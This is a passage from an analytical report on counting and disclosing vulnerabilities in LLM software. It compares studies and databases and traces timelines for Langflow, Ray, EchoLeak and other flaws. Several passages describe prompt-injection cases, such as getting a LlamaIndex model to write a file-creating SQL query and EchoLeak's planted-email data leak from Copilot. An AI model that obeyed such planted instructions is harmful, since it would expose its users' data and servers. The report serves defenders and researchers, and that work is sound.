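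*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* covers far fewer records in more detail. A search of the GitHub Advisory Database for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain" found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common weakness type was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of saved data, with 22 each. None of the ten most common types is specific to language models. About four-fifths of the advisories listed a fix.

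The researchers conclude that LLM software has inherited old weaknesses and shows no sign of new ones. This may be partly due to how people label records. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a general injection type that existed long before language models, so a count of weakness types would include EchoLeak as an old kind of flaw.

The team therefore also looked at how each attack reached the faulty code. They first removed 35 advisories for packages unrelated to LLMs, which the keywords had caught by mistake. Two of the researchers then read 100 of the remaining 260, chosen at random, and labelled them with the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10. Their agreement before discussion was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They labelled 44 advisories as supply chain problems, 20 as excessive agency (giving the model too much power to act) and 18 as prompt injection.

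Thirty-seven advisories had several labels. In one of them, an attacker's prompt influences the arguments that the model gives to a tool, and the application passes those arguments to a command line. The developer can see what to repair from the weakness type, command injection. A tester who wants to try the same attack on another application also needs to know that it came in through a prompt. GitHub's format has no field for this, so somebody has to read the description to find out.

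### Flaws that pass through the model

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. It counts a flaw as an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability if an attack on it works only when the model does something, such as writing code or a database query that the application runs, choosing a tool and its inputs, or producing output that another part of the program handles unsafely.

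One example is CVE-2024-12911, a flaw in the LlamaIndex framework. LlamaIndex lets people question a database in plain language. A language model translates the question into SQL, and the framework runs it. An attacker could get the model to write a query with SQLite's ATTACH DATABASE command, which can create files on the server. The attack depends on the model writing the harmful query.

CVE-2024-11394 is a vulnerability in Transformers, a widely used library for running language models. An attacker can exploit it without a model producing any text, because a malicious model file runs the attacker's code when somebody loads it. Ma and colleagues call this an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability.

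The team looked for cases of both kinds by searching the NVD, the GitHub Advisory Database and OSV for the 230 open-source components listed by the bounty programme Huntr. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 records. Five security researchers labelled each one independently, tracing the attack from the attacker's input to the point where it did harm, and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 2,772 unrelated to LLMs. Of the other 116, 75 were ecosystem flaws, and in 41, or 1.4% of all the records, the attack passed through the model. The team found a similar proportion in an earlier dataset of 1,229 flaws, of which only 11 needed the model.

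In 20 of the 41 flaws, the application ran code or an expression that the model had written. Seven involved database queries, seven involved tools or agent actions, and the rest involved unsafe display or processing of the model's output. Slightly more than half of the 41 were rated critical, a larger share than among other flaws. The size of the difference is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives it as 15.5 percentage points over ecosystem flaws and the main text gives it as 28.8. Flaws that let an attacker run code on a server score high in any kind of software, so the ratings may reflect what these applications do with the model's output more than the model itself.

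### How hard the flaws are to repair

Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI programs could repair the 116 flaws. They paired five repair programs with four language models, making 20 combinations. A repair counted only if it blocked the known attack and several variants without breaking the software's normal functions. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that pass through the model and 36.6% of the ecosystem flaws.

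In a failed repair of the LlamaIndex flaw, for example, the repair program blocked any query containing certain dangerous words, including harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's permission system to forbid the action, however the query was worded. The identity check in the shop's order lookup works similarly.

The gap in repair rates between the two kinds of flaw varied a lot across combinations of agent and model. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 54% of the flaws that pass through the model and 56% of the ecosystem flaws. Other differences between the flaws may explain part of the average gap. Before any adjustment, the odds of repairing a flaw that passes through the model were 0.58 times the odds for an ecosystem flaw. Adjusting for programming language, severity or year one at a time hardly changed the ratio.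 Adjusting for everything together raised it to 0.78, but Ma and colleagues give no confidence interval for that figure.

There is better evidence that these repairs take more work. The developers' own fixes changed a median of 43 lines for flaws that pass through the model, compared with 14 for ecosystem flaws. The tests replayed harmful outputs prepared in advance instead of using a live model. A successful repair therefore stops a bad query from doing damage but may not stop the model from writing one.

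### Why the counts differ so much

The year 2024 is useful for comparing counts of AI vulnerabilities because it was complete when the companies counted. Jordan (2025) counted four in *State of AI Vulnerability 2025*, an article for the security company Fluency. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 1,583 in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro. Jordan also mentions a count of over 400 by Wallarm, which sells API security, and criticises that count for including almost anything connected with an API.

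Some of the difference comes from how people search. Jordan searched the NVD for flaws in AI frameworks and the products built with them. The 2025 list leaves out the serious PyTorch flaw from that April but includes ASUS AI Suite 3, a utility for controlling a computer's motherboard. Girnus and colleagues filtered records by keyword and then had a language model check the matches. This method finds many more records, but the total depends on the keywords and on how broadly the model applies the label "AI".

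The choice of products matters at least as much. Graphics processors and other AI hardware account for 3,127 of the 6,086 AI vulnerabilities that Girnus and colleagues counted between 2018 and 2025. That category includes NVIDIA's drivers, which people also install to play games. Other teams started from a fixed list of libraries or vendors. Moia, Meneses and Sanz, in *An Analysis of Real-World Vulnerabilities and Root Causes*, found 719 CVE records for 93 LLM-related libraries between 2019 and 2024. Only a little over a third of the libraries had any records, so adding or removing one library could change the total considerably. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* used a list of 50 AI vendors and counted more than 1,250 CVE records.

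Counts also depend on whether they include flaws that can be exploited without involving the model. All four flaws on Jordan's list for 2024 were prompt injections, which do involve the model. The 2025 list, which covers only part of the year, has 13 entries, three of them prompt injections. Others include unsafe file loading in BentoML, a tool for running models, and flaws in NVIDIA's software for isolating programs on a server. The apparent rise from four to 13 comes entirely from flaws other than prompt injection.

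| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 2024 | Flaws in AI frameworks and products built with them | 4 |
| Jordan | Part of 2025 | The same | 13 |
| Ma and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Flaws that need the model, in 230 components | 41 |
| *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* | January 2025 to January 2026 | GitHub advisories that match LLM keywords | 295 |
| Moia and colleagues | 2019–2024 | CVE records for 93 libraries | 719 |
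| Expel | Up to publication | CVE records for 50 vendors | Over 1,250 |
| Maugeri | 2021–2025 | CVE records that AI agents judged relevant to AI | About 2,000 |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | CVE records that match keywords and pass a check by a language model | 2,130 |

Even the careful studies use different definitions of what is related to LLMs. The GitHub team found 226 advisories in just over a year for packages whose main purpose is to run or manage language models. Ma and colleagues found only 116 related flaws in three years, although they searched GitHub's database and two others. Ma and colleagues used a different list of components, but they must also have required a much closer connection between the flaw and a language model.

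The most useful count depends on the reader's purpose. A company that runs models on its own servers needs to know about faulty graphics drivers, so the Trend Micro figure is more useful to it. The shop rents its model, so it has no such drivers to patch. Someone studying new ways of attacking models would learn more from the 41 flaws that pass through the model than from thousands of driver bugs.

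A rising count doesn't necessarily mean software is getting worse. Girnus and colleagues' total rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, largely because Google had audited its TensorFlow library. They attribute the later growth to a wider range of products, but their numbers still depend on where people look for flaws. Huntr's decision to stop taking reports on open-source software could lower future counts without making any library safer.

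### The OWASP ranking compared with the records

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), two leaders of the OWASP project, checked whether their experts' ranking of risks matched recorded incidents. They started with a survey in which about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks. They then ranked the same risks by how often each appeared in a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had usable labels.

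Most of these "incidents" are records of flaws. The CVE list, the GitHub Advisory Database and OSV supplied 6,297 of the 6,639, or 95%. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of news reports about harm involving AI. A flaw can have a CVE record even if no one has used it in an attack, so the comparison mainly tests the experts against the contents of vulnerability databases.

Three language models labelled the incidents. In 2,394 cases their consensus was that none of the 20 risks applied, for example because the report concerned a biased hiring tool that didn't use a language model. A statistical model then corrected the counts for labelling errors. Of the labels that were checked, about 93% were right for prompt injection, but only 13% were right for weaknesses in the databases that many applications use for retrieval.

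The two rankings agreed only weakly (Cohen's kappa 0.20, 90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), and the agreement could be due to chance. Both put sensitive information disclosure near the top. The table shows the five largest disagreements. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way of connecting models to tools.

| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
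| Poisoning of an agent's stored memory | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through MCP tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Deliberate misuse of LLMs as a weapon | 17 | 8 |

The incident ranks are very uncertain. Prompt injection could plausibly rank anywhere from 4th to 18th. Misinformation ranks high in large part because of news stories about deepfakes, and nobody measured the accuracy of those stories' labels.

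Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking robust. Their main evidence is that when four language models relabelled a test set, none produced a clearly better incident ranking. Three of the four had also labelled the full collection. The result suggests that the choice of model has little effect on the incident ranking, but it can't show that the experts were right. OWASP's published list also gives the expert vote three times the weight of the incident data, so it was likely to keep the experts' order regardless of that data.

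The answer key for this test relies on one reviewer, an author of the project, who decided the correct label for 1,200 incidents. The reviewer's first labels, made without seeing the models' answers, differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time. The reviewer ultimately overruled the models in 553 cases. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that a second, independent reviewer is needed.

Lambros and Wilson also used the same 20 risks to classify 46 incidents involving AI agents, compiled by another OWASP group. Their labels matched the other group's 26% of the time, or for about 12 incidents if each had one label. This figure measures whether the two groups sort incidents in the same way. It does not directly measure how well the expert ranking matches reality. Choosing at random from 20 risks would produce a match about 5% of the time, so the labels contain some information. Lambros and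 Wilson describe the result as modest corroboration, but nearly three-quarters of the labels did not match, which is a reason not to trust exact counts for each risk.

Some researchers attribute prompt injection's low rank among incidents to companies actively defending against it, which makes successful public attacks rarer. This is hard to accept as the main reason, because adaptive attackers got past most of the published defences they faced in tests. The rules for what gets a record probably explain more of the low rank.

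### What never becomes a record

A database of CVE records contains only flaws that somebody found, reported and judged eligible. Jailbreaks are often judged ineligible, because they aren't defects in a particular product or because the company's policy excludes them. A jailbreak may not even be reported if the person who finds it has nowhere to send a report, as at many of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues checked. A flaw in a software library is much more likely to get a record.

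Suppose people discover 1,000 jailbreaks and 1,000 library flaws in a year. If 1% of the jailbreaks and 50% of the library flaws get CVE records, the database will contain 10 jailbreaks and 500 library flaws. A researcher who counts the records will conclude that jailbreaks make up about 2% of AI flaws, when they are half. If the number of jailbreaks doubles, their share of the records will still be below 4%.

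The small number of jailbreaks in the CVE list is therefore not evidence that jailbreaks are rare, and the same applies to other kinds of model behaviour. None of the 100 GitHub advisories the researchers labelled involved misinformation or a leaked system prompt, but the researchers note that this may reflect what people report rather than how often these problems occur.

Developers' discussions give some idea of how much the records leave out. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025) collected 2.2 million posts from AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Only about 1% contained obvious security words such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". The team trained a small language model to recognise security discussions that don't use those words, and it flagged 14% of the posts, or 312,868. They report that the number of security issues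 developers raise has grown much faster than formal CVE reporting.

This doesn't mean that hundreds of thousands of flaws are missing from the CVE list, because many posts can concern one problem. For example, when attackers hid a cryptocurrency miner in the Ultralytics package, users of several other projects reported it. Nguyen and colleagues also define security broadly, and conflicts between software versions were among the most common problems in the 753 posts they analysed by hand. The 14% figure is also uncertain, because their final test of the language model used only 100 posts, 18 of them about security.

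The posts include problems that seldom appear in vulnerability databases, such as models that produce malicious output or reveal sensitive data. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers often had no concrete solution for problems with models and data. Researchers cannot tell from the posts or the CVE records how often such problems occur in use. They would need a representative sample of conversations with working applications, including those in which nothing went wrong.

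## Whether records reach defenders before attackers use the flaw

A CVE record can reach defenders after attackers have started using the flaw. Attackers were using a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, about a day and a half before its CVE record appeared. An earlier record would have given Langflow's users more warning. It would have done little for Copilot's users in the case of the EchoLeak flaw, because Microsoft had repaired Copilot before it published the record.

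### The dates that matter

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in software that the shop uses. Five dates determine how long the shop is exposed:

- the private report, when the maintainers learn about the flaw
- the fix, when users can install a repaired version
- the public record, which may be the maintainers' own advisory, a CVE record or both
- detection, when the shop's scanner can recognise the flaw or its firewall has a rule that blocks the attack
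- the first known attack

A flaw's vulnerability record may be published before or after the first known attack. That attack is the earliest one that somebody noticed and reported, so attacks may have started sooner. A researcher's demonstration doesn't count as an attack, because it shows only that one is possible.

Publishing a vulnerability record faster can shorten the time between the maintainers' advisory and the shop's alert. It doesn't speed up the maintainers' fix or ensure that the shop's developers install it. If attackers find the flaw before anyone else does, there is nothing to publish yet.

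### Langflow's first flaw

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting components on a screen. In 2025 and again in 2026, researchers found that anyone who could reach a Langflow server over the network could run their own code on it without logging in. If the shop had built its assistant with Langflow, an attacker could have stolen the password to the order database without writing to the chatbot.

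Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai found the first flaw. Its record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), appeared on 7 April 2025 and lists every release before 1.3.0 as affected. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) on 5 May. Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) treated that listing as confirmation of real attacks.

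The record appeared 28 days before that confirmation. An organization that scanned its software every week and upgraded promptly would have been safe by 5 May. It might still have upgraded too late to stop the first attackers. The KEV date is when CISA had enough evidence of exploitation, so the attacks must have started earlier.

### Langflow's second flaw

Langflow's developers fixed the first flaw by requiring a login for the feature that ran the code. A second feature also ran code supplied by visitors, but it had to work without a login because it served public workflows. Aviral Srivastava reported the second flaw privately on 26 February 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026).

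The best evidence on the attacks comes from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Sysdig, which sells software for detecting attacks on cloud systems, set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys within hours of the public advisory and recorded the attacks on them. The CVE record is MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), and NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives the dates of CISA's actions.

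| Date in 2026 (UTC where a time is given) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Srivastava reports the flaw |
| 17 March, 20:05 | Langflow's advisory appears on GitHub |
| 18 March, 16:04 | First attack on Sysdig's decoys |
| 20 March, 04:52 | CVE record appears |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to KEV |
| 8 April | CISA's deadline for US federal agencies |
| 13 April | Langflow announces version 1.9, with the fix |

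The first known attack came 20 hours after the advisory and 37 hours before the CVE record. About 25 hours after the advisory, an attacker was copying the decoys' stored settings, which on a real Langflow server usually include database passwords and access keys. Some attackers put the CVE number in the name of their test workflow before the CVE list had a public record under that number.

Sysdig saw attacks on its decoys from six internet addresses in 48 hours. It thinks four probably belonged to one operator and two to another, so there may have been only two attackers. The decoys can't show how many companies lost data. They would also have missed any attack before Sysdig set them up and any attacker who targeted a specific company instead of scanning the internet.

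If the CVE record had appeared with the advisory, a feed that depends on the CVE list could have warned its customers 57 hours sooner, before the first known attack. A company in London would have had most of a working day to react. It could have taken the server off the internet, disabled public workflows and replaced its access keys, but it could not have installed a stable release with the fix, because Langflow (2026) didn't announce version 1.9 for almost four weeks.

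### The wrong fixed version

Langflow 1.8.2 did not fix the flaw, although many users thought it did. It was the newest stable version, its release notes mentioned a fix, and the NVD and the GitHub Advisory Database both listed it as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, found that a public exploit still worked on it. They are researchers at JFrog, which sells software security tools, but Langflow's maintainers confirmed the result and corrected the entry in GitHub's database.

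GitHub, which published the original CVE record, correctly listed every version before 1.9.0 as affected and never had to change that range. A scanner that used GitHub's version field would have flagged 1.8.2, while one that used the NVD's list at that time would have cleared it. Enrichment therefore made the record worse for customers who relied on the added data. CISA's 21 May update to its own addition still labelled the 1.8.2 release as a patch, almost two months after the JFrog test.

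The development versions caused similar confusion. The Hacker News named 1.9.0.dev8 as the version with the fix, but the NVD later listed every development version up to dev11 as vulnerable. Engelberg and Ouzan recommended a nightly build and found that their exploit failed against dev18. A company that installed dev8 in March may therefore have been exposed for as long as one that installed 1.8.2.

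CISA's deadline fell five days before Langflow announced version 1.9. Federal agencies could still comply, because CISA's instructions let them apply other protections or stop using the product. For a company outside the government, the KEV entry was a useful sign of urgency, but it came a week after the first known attack.

An automated red-teaming run on the shop's assistant almost certainly wouldn't have found either Langflow flaw, because the tool would have sent messages to the assistant and judged its replies, while the attacks went to other parts of the server and didn't involve the model. Reading the source code was more productive. Srivastava found the second flaw that way, and the security company depthfirst used its own analysis software to find a critical flaw in the same public-workflow feature. It's unclear whether these are the same flaw. Levin (2026), in *depthfirst Finds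 Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow*, says that standard scanners raise many false alarms on Langflow, probably because running users' code is one of its normal functions.

The record of the first flaw could also have helped someone find the second. It showed that Langflow had run code from strangers in one place, which was a good reason to check the other places where Langflow runs code. But a firewall rule for the first flaw would not have stopped the second attack, because that attack's request went to a different address on the server.

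### Ray's disputed flaw

Ray is an open-source framework for spreading AI computing work over many machines. Its developer, Anyscale, designed it for closed networks. Anyone who can reach the part of a Ray server that accepts jobs can submit one containing their own code. Anyscale doesn't regard this as a vulnerability, because its documentation tells customers to keep strangers off the network.

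In late 2023, several researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four in version 2.8.1 and disputed the fifth, according to SC Media's *Flaw in Ray AI framework potentially leaks sensitive data of workloads*. MITRE published the record of the disputed flaw, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), on 28 November 2023. The record is tagged "disputed" and summarizes Anyscale's position.

Oligo Security, which sells software that protects running applications, later found Ray servers that attackers had taken over to mine cryptocurrency. The first mining program it noticed dated from 21 February 2024, 85 days after the record. One affected server had accepted connections from the internet since 5 September 2023, so the break-in might have come before the record, as TechTarget reported. That date is weak evidence, because an open port shows only that an attacker could have got in. Oligo didn't classify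 the case as a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the maintainers know about it.

Oligo Security wrote on 26 March 2024, in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, that most scanners examining software without running it didn't report the flaw, because of the dispute. The record was also hard for scanners to use. Its original part had "n/a" for the vendor, product and version. CISA filled in the names but listed only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two the researchers had tested, so a strict match would miss a server running any other release.

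Even a perfect version list would have been a poor test of which Ray servers were in danger, because the danger depends mainly on whether strangers can reach the server. A Ray server on a closed network is fairly safe whatever its version.

After Oligo's report, Anyscale released a free tool that checks whether a server's ports are open to the internet, according to Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024). Ray users need to know this, and they can't learn it from a list of versions.

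The problem grew after the record was published. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* describes new attacks on the same flaw and counts more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. The count includes any server an attacker could reach, whether or not it is known to have been broken into. Ray has offered login tokens since version 2.52.0, but they are optional, so upgrading without switching them on does not make a company safer.

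CISA's assessment of the flaw, dated three days after Oligo's first report, mentions public exploit code but no real attacks. As of May 2026, MITRE's copy of the record still had no KEV entry. One possible reason is that agencies must follow the vendor's instructions for flaws in KEV, and Ray's vendor denied that there was a flaw. A company that patched only what was in KEV would have ignored Ray.

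A red-teaming tool aimed at a chatbot would have missed this flaw too, because the attack targets the machines behind the application. A simple external scan of the company's network would have had a good chance of finding it.

### Two prompt injections

Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft reserved a CVE identifier for it on 9 April, finished the fix in May and published the record in June. Researchers demonstrated the attack, but nobody has reported a real one. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* repeats Microsoft's statement that there had been none. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it runs the servers, but it could have missed an attack that looked like a normal email followed by a normal question.

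The record appeared in June, after the flaw had been patched, so it helped nobody find, patch or block the flaw. Customers were exposed from January to May. An earlier record would have warned both customers and attackers, and customers could have responded only by restricting what Copilot was allowed to read.

Automated tools can also misjudge a record like this one. In November 2026, the copy in GCVE (2025) showed a score of 7.2% from EPSS, which estimates the probability that a flaw will be attacked in the next 30 days. That score ranked EchoLeak above 94% of all scored flaws, a year and a half after Microsoft had fixed it. A company that sorted its alerts by this score would have put an already fixed flaw near the top.

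Of the flaws described here, EchoLeak is the one a red-teaming run might most plausibly have found. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison identifies three conditions that make such leaks possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Copilot met all three, and a tool that planted instructions in test emails would have tested the right kind of input. It would still have needed wording that got past Microsoft's filters. A customer who found the flaw this way could have reported it or restricted Copilot, but couldn't have repaired it.

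Customers can act more easily on the record for DeepSeek-Reasonix because they install the program themselves. The prompt-injection record, dated November 2026, names the release to install, so they could update on the day they read it. The version numbers don't show how long the maintainers had known about the flaw or whether anyone had already used it. A red-teaming run could plausibly also have found this flaw if the tester had planted text where the program would read it.

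### What the wider figures show

Langflow had at least three entries in KEV by late May 2026. CISA added the third, CVE-2025-34291, on 21 May, according to The Hacker News. The flaw is a failure to check which website a request comes from. Langflow servers are attractive targets because they often hold keys to cloud accounts, databases and AI services. They can also offer their workflows as tools to other applications, according to Langflow's package page, so a break-in may affect more than the server itself.

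Three entries for one product show that attackers target AI components, but not how often. Even a count of KEV entries for all AI software would understate exploitation, because someone has to notice an attack and give CISA convincing evidence of it. Every entry also needs a CVE identifier, so KEV can't include a jailbreak that never got one or a flaw in an assistant that the shop built for itself.

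The two Langflow flaws with full timelines can't show whether attackers are getting faster, because the reported intervals measure different things. The 28 days in 2025 run from the CVE record to CISA's confirmation, while the 20 hours in 2026 run from the advisory to an attack on a decoy. The 2026 flaw took five days to go from CVE record to CISA's confirmation.

Sysdig cites broader figures from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVE records. In that data, the median time from disclosure to attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. By 2023, 44% of the flaws that attackers used had a working attack within 24 hours of disclosure. Companies take a median of about 20 days to install a patch.

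These figures cover all kinds of software and stop before 2025, so they are only indirect evidence about AI components today. They may also exaggerate the change. If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, recent years will look faster than they are, because some of the slower attacks haven't happened yet. For example, suppose attackers eventually use five flaws from each year, 1, 10, 100, 800 and 1,000 days after disclosure. The median is 100 days, but a count made one year after disclosure would include only the first three and give a median of 10 days. A fall from two years to a few hours is probably too large for this effect to explain fully.

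The median also leaves out every flaw that nobody attacks, which is most of them, so it doesn't mean the shop has only hours to deal with each new alert. A monthly patching routine is still too slow for a server that strangers can reach and that runs their code without a login.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Attackers can also learn where to look from a published advisory. Langflow's advisory identified the vulnerable part of the server and described the mistake. No exploit code was public when the first attack came, and Sysdig concludes that the attackers worked from the advisory alone. They had a usable attack within a day, but defenders had to wait 27 days for a stable fix.

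This is a good argument for having the fix ready before publishing, but a weaker one for keeping flaws secret. Langflow's attempted repair was already in a public development version, so a skilled attacker could have compared the old code with the new. Depthfirst had announced a flaw in the same feature five weeks before the advisory, so other people were evidently studying that code. If Langflow had said nothing until 13 April, its users would have had no reason to take their servers offline, and an attacker who found the flaw independently could have exploited it undisturbed.

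Maintainers can reduce the harm by publishing the affected versions and a temporary protection before the technical details. But the delay hinders defenders, who need the details to write a blocking rule or check whether a fix works. Engelberg and Ouzan needed a public exploit to show that version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable.

Attackers could learn about the flaw in Ray from its vulnerability record, but because the flaw was disputed, many scanners did not warn users who had left their Ray systems exposed.

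Publishing EchoLeak put Copilot's users at little risk because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, but it could have helped people attack other assistants with the same weakness. Aim Security's article explained the method, which the CVE record did not, so both attackers and testers could learn from it.

### Protection that needs no record

A company can block some attacks without knowing about the flaw. Keeping the servers off the public internet would have stopped outsiders from exploiting both Langflow flaws and the one in Ray. With EchoLeak, removing any one of Willison's three conditions would have prevented the leak, although an assistant that can't read emails from outside is much less useful.

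Sysdig also argues for software that watches for suspicious behaviour, such as a program that suddenly reads password files or contacts an unfamiliar server. It says its existing rules covered the Langflow attackers' actions without needing details of the CVE. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and an alert may come after the attacker has taken the keys. The approach is still useful because attackers who exploit a new flaw often do familiar things afterwards.

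The table shows what a record can add for each kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | What a record enables | How soon | What it leaves open when the method is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component flaw | A scanner finds the faulty version; the company upgrades or isolates the server | Within days of the advisory if the version data are right; a stable fix may take weeks | Attacks before publication, and the same mistake elsewhere in the software |
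| Application flaw in an installed product | Users find their version and upgrade | When the record and the fix are both public | The same technique used on other products |
| Application flaw in a hosted service | Customers search for past leaks and reconsider what the service may read | Usually after the repair; about five months after the report for EchoLeak | The whole period before the provider's repair |
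| Application flaw in a company's own product | Normally nothing, because there is no record | Never | Everything the company's own tests and access limits miss |
| Model behaviour flaw | Rarely a CVE record; a published attack lets others test their own applications | When someone publishes the attack | Reworded versions and attacks that nobody has published |
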